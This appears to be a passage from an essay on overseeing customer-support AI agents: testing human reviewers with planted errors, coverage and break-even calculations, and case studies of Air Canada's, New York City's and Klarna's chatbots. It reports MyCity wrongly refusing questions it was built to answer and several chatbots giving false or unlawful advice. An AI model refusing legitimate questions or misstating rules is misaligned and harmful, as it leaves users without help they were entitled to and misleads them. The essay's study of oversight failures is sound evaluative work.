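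These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism because it requires more than someone's presence. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require a test of whether they catch any. Awareness is also a weak remedy for automation bias, since an employee who knows about the bias can still approve her sixtieth request of the hour without reading it. A regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" without evidence that people catch errors, and a company that had tested its reviewers would be much better placed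 to respond.

### How to test a checkpoint

The most direct test is to plant errors, as Armstrong and Shah recommend. The shop takes past refunds where it knows the right decision and changes one fact in each, such as the delivery date, the amount or the destination account. It leaves evidence of the error where the supervisor could find it, then mixes these cases into her normal work. Software blocks payment on the planted cases whatever she decides.

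If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. The shop can then estimate how many real errors she misses. If she correctly stopped 18 wrong refunds last month and her catch rate is 60%, the agent probably made about 30 errors and 12 of them got through.

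This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Anyone would question a $9,000 refund for a pair of headphones, so the shop would learn very little from planting one. Planting too many errors is also a mistake, because a supervisor who finds one in every fifth case will look harder than she does when errors are rare. The shop should also spread them over the day, since Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session.

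The test also needs correct refunds that look suspicious, such as a large but valid one, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The shop would then lose customers whose valid refunds were refused.

Ordinary records of approval times, edits and rejections are easier to collect. Each can mislead if the shop looks at it alone, as can the planted errors.

| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
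|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Few | The planted errors were harder to spot than real ones |
| Actions rejected | Almost none | The agent is rarely wrong |
| Drafts edited | Almost none | The drafts are good |
| Time per decision | Shorter than it takes to read the case | The reviewer recognises a routine case at once |

Planted errors help to show whether a supervisor who rejects only 1% of refunds has a good agent or isn't checking its work. If she catches 90% of the planted errors, the agent is probably good, but if she catches 10%, she is approving refunds without checking them.

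An average review time can hide rushed approvals. If a supervisor approves 90 refunds in two seconds each and spends three minutes on each of the other ten, her average is about 20 seconds, which may seem acceptable. The shop should look at the full range of times and check whether she slows down for large or unusual refunds.

Takeovers need a different test, because the supervisor has to repair a conversation as well as spot an error. The shop could have its monitoring software alert the supervisor after one sign of frustration in a random half of its chats, and after three in the rest. It would then compare repeat contacts and ratings across all the chats in each half, including those she never joined. This would avoid comparing angry customers with calm ones, and would measure the effect of timing, for which the Taobao data provided only suggestive evidence.

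If a supervisor does badly on these tests, reminding her to be careful is unlikely to help much. The shop could send her fewer cases, show her the warehouse record beside each request, or require her to type the refund amount before approving it. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent with no human approval, but with tested software limits and a safe way to stop, may be safer than one whose human backup is unreliable. If the supervisor catches one planted error in ten, lowering the limit on what the agent can pay would probably prevent more losses than her approval does.

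## Is the added reliability worth the work a bounded system turns away?

Lowering the limit on what a refund agent can pay prevents some losses but leaves more refunds for staff. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs compared with a handover, and on whether someone competent handles the requests the agent turns away. Air Canada, New York City and the payments company Klarna have all deployed public support chatbots. Air Canada's and New York City's chatbots gave wrong answers even on the subjects they were limited to.

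### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests. A bounded system answers 600 of them and gets 95% right, while a general system answers all 1,000 and gets 88% right. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the bounded system may have answered only the easy requests. If the general system got 97% of the same 600 right and 74.5% of the other 400, its overall accuracy would still be 88%, but it would have made only 18 errors on the shared requests, compared with 30 for the bounded system.

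Coverage is the share of incoming requests that a system handles itself. With selective prediction, a developer can vary coverage by moving the confidence threshold. At a high threshold, the system answers only the requests it is surest about and makes few errors. Lowering the threshold adds harder requests, so the error rate among answered requests usually rises with coverage until it reaches the overall error rate at 100% coverage.

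Suppose the general system makes 18 errors on the 600 requests with the highest confidence scores, 32 on the next 200 and 70 on the last 200. Its error rate is 3% at 60% coverage, about 6% at 80% and 12% at 100%. If the confidence scores were useless, the line would be flat at 12%, and turning requests away would not make the remaining answers more accurate.

A product with a fixed boundary usually gives only one point on this graph, so a tester should compare it with other systems at the same coverage. Here, at 60% coverage, the bounded system has a 5% error rate and the general system has a 3% error rate, so the shop would do better to use the general system with a confidence threshold.

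The average error rate also understates how often the system fails on the requests added last. Going from 80% to 100% coverage raises the overall error rate by only six points, but the system gets 35% of the added requests wrong. The shop needs that 35% figure to decide whether to let the system answer them.

A fair comparison therefore has to report coverage and errors per 1,000 incoming requests, counting unanswered requests in the total. It should also report wrongful refusals, which are requests the system turned away but was supposed to answer. The number of requests sent to a person should be reported along with their outcomes, because a customer who reaches a competent employee may lose a few minutes, while one who gets only an apology still has the problem.

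### A break-even calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Assume that the bounded system sends its other 400 requests to people, who answer all of them correctly. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an error cost *h* and a handover cost *c*. The bounded system then produces 970 correct answers, 30 errors and 400 handovers, for a net value of 970 − 30*h* − 400*c*. The general system's net value is 880 − 120*h*. The bounded system is better when

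*c* < 0.225(1 + *h*).

The 0.225 is the 90 errors avoided divided by the 400 handovers. The formula multiplies by 1 + *h* because avoiding an error both gains the value of a correct answer and prevents the loss from a wrong one.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $2 to the shop and a handover also costs $2, so *c* is 1. If customers ask which colours a pair of headphones comes in, a wrong answer might cost $2 in annoyance and lost sales. Then *h* is 1 and the limit on *c* is 0.45, so handovers are too expensive. If customers ask for refunds and a wrong decision costs $18, *h* is 9 and the limit is 2.25, so the bounded system is clearly better.

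| | Bounded system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy on answered requests | 95% | 88% |
| Errors per 1,000 requests | 30 | 120 |
| Handovers | 400 | 0 |
| Net value, low harm (*h* = 1, *c* = 1) | 540 | 760 |
| Net value, high harm (*h* = 9, *c* = 1) | 300 | −200 |

The result depends heavily on how often the people who take the handovers answer correctly. If they do so with probability *q*, the bounded system is better when *c* < (*q* − 0.775)(1 + *h*). In the high-harm case, the limit on *c* is 1.55 if staff are right 93% of the time, so the bounded system is still better. At 85%, the limit falls to 0.75 and the general system is better. Below 77.5%, the bounded system is worse even if *c* is zero, because staff and system together make more errors than the general system alone.

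If nobody handles the 400 requests and an unanswered request is worth nothing, the bounded system is better only when *h* is above about 3.4. Turning a request away can also do harm, for instance if a customer misses a deadline while looking for help elsewhere. In that case, *h* would have to be even higher.

A shop can set different policies for different requests, such as letting a general model answer questions about colours and sending doubtful refunds to a supervisor. This works only if the software can tell the two kinds of request apart, and customers often combine them in one message.

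### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and did not get the reduction.

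Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

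Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The case is often cited as a failure of generative AI, but the chatbot may have been a much simpler program with an outdated reply. Either way, the tribunal held the company responsible for a wrong statement on its own website.

A much tighter bound on the chatbot's reply would probably have helped, such as showing the policy page's own text whenever someone asked about refunds. A limit on its actions would have made no difference, because in this conversation it only gave information, and Moffatt had to submit a form to ask for the money. A topic filter would not have helped either, since bereavement fares are an ordinary subject for an airline.

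A handover to an employee might not have helped. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada that day and asked a representative how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after the trip. An employee can correct a chatbot's mistake only if the customer mentions it or the employee can read the conversation.

The ruling also shows why a shop should estimate *h* as an average that includes rare, expensive errors. If 99 out of 100 wrong answers cost $5 each and the other costs $812, the average is about $13, more than twice the typical cost.

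### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners find and understand the city's rules. The Markup (2024) obtained a recording of a panel on which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

Journalists who tested the chatbot in 2024 found that it gave advice that would lead businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers stated that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Other answers stated that shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020, and the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage.

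The city had restricted the chatbot's subject and given it no power to issue licences or permits, but it still gave false answers about the subject it was built to explain. The city then improved some answers, added a warning not to treat them as legal advice, and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 the city widened that range to include general city services.

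The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers and refused questions it should have answered. It refused a question about business waste as outside its subject, then gave a detailed answer when auditors asked the same question again. Small changes in wording, or writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the result. The agency analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it left 23 unanswered, including who the mayor was. The audit does not explain how the agency chose these questions, so the chatbot's overall rate of wrongful refusals may have been much lower than the 48% in this sample.

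The dispute over the chatbot's accuracy was largely about which questions to count. The agency claimed more than 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts recorded in one part of its report instead of the number of questions users had asked. When all questions were counted, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The agency had also left out answers it labelled as having room for improvement.

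User feedback had the same problem. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The agency put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who said nothing as satisfied. The auditors put it at 71% of ratings, but people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure is an error rate, which the city could have estimated by having experts grade the responses to a random sample of questions, including those the chatbot refused.

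Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. At the rate of use in July and August 2025, the chatbot would have received about 31,000 questions over its life, at a cost of roughly $16 each. This estimate is rough because use may have varied and The Markup reports that the cost of maintaining the chatbot was unclear.

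A tighter boundary would have helped if it had restricted the chatbot's answers as well as its subject. The chatbot could have answered questions about tips, wages, cash and tenants with a short text approved by the city's lawyers, and sent other legal questions to an employee. In the refusal that auditors recorded, it apologized without answering the question or referring the user to a person or another source.

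### Klarna's support assistant

In February 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a support assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. *Klarna*, a page on OpenAI's own site, claims that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's support chats. The page also claims that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year.

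In May 2025, Klarna began recruiting people for customer support again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality", according to CX Dive (2025). He promised customers would always be able to reach a person. Julie Geller, an outside analyst, said customers had complained about impersonal service and limited access to human help.

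The available figures do not support Tuck School of Business's description of Klarna as having scaled down its AI system. In May 2025 Klarna's spokesperson said the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance support agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* (2025) reports that the company wanted to rely less on outsourcing and have its own people take the harder cases. Siemiatkowski still expects the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

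The evidence on savings is mixed. In November 2025 Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, but CX Dive (2025) pointed out that quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. This does not disprove the savings, because active users grew by 32% over the same period and spending per active user fell by about 10%.

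Klarna's earlier accounts are a better reason for doubt. Fintech Takes (2025), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, notes that annual customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million between 2022 and 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in 2024, the year it launched. Klarna had already cut these costs in other ways, so the assistant may not have caused all of the later fall.

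Klarna's claim about satisfaction is also hard to interpret. If the assistant takes the simple requests and people take the difficult ones, equal ratings do not mean the two are equally good, because customers with simple problems might have given a person a higher rating. To test this, Klarna would need to randomly assign some simple requests to people and compare the ratings.

Klarna's assistant could manage refunds and returns as well as answer questions, so its boundary was wider than those of the other two chatbots. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. Sending those questions to human staff sooner would probably have helped. Reducing the assistant's coverage across the board might not have helped, since Leggett considered many of Klarna's inquiries simple and repetitive enough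 for AI. Klarna's remedy was to make human staff easier to reach and to invest in their work. This fits the break-even calculation, in which the quality of the staff matters as much as the number of handovers.

### Resolution and handover rates

A resolution rate is the share of requests that a system settles without a person. Companies can define "settled" generously, for example by counting every chat in which the customer did not ask for an employee, including those where the customer gave up. Klarna says its assistant "handled" two-thirds of inquiries, but not how many of those customers got what they needed. The fall in repeat inquiries suggests that many did, but this is also Klarna's claim, and the company has not said how it measured repeats. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna (2026) credits AI with greater productivity but gives no resolution or handover rate.

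The Taobao trial allows a rough independent estimate of how much work an agent finishes by itself. Employees took over about 65% of the agent's chats that the researchers classified. If those chats were typical of the 5.8% that the agent could handle, it finished about 2% of all chats alone.

Klarna's figure of two-thirds is the share of chats its assistant handled, while the 2% estimate for Taobao is the share Alibaba's agent finished without help. Alibaba also chose to let its agent try very few chats. The gap therefore does not mean that Klarna's figure is false, but neither figure is a good basis for predicting how many requests another shop's agent will settle.

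The shop can measure this by following a random sample of requests for, say, a week. For each one, it would record whether the agent or an employee gave the final answer, whether that answer was right, and whether the customer came back or gave up. To learn whether the boundary is too tight, the shop could also have the agent draft answers to a random sample of the requests it normally turns away, and have employees grade the drafts before any customer sees them. If 190 of 200 drafts about late returns are right, the shop can use an error rate of about 5% in its break-even calculation for those requests. It can then let the agent answer questions about late returns while keeping its other limits in place.
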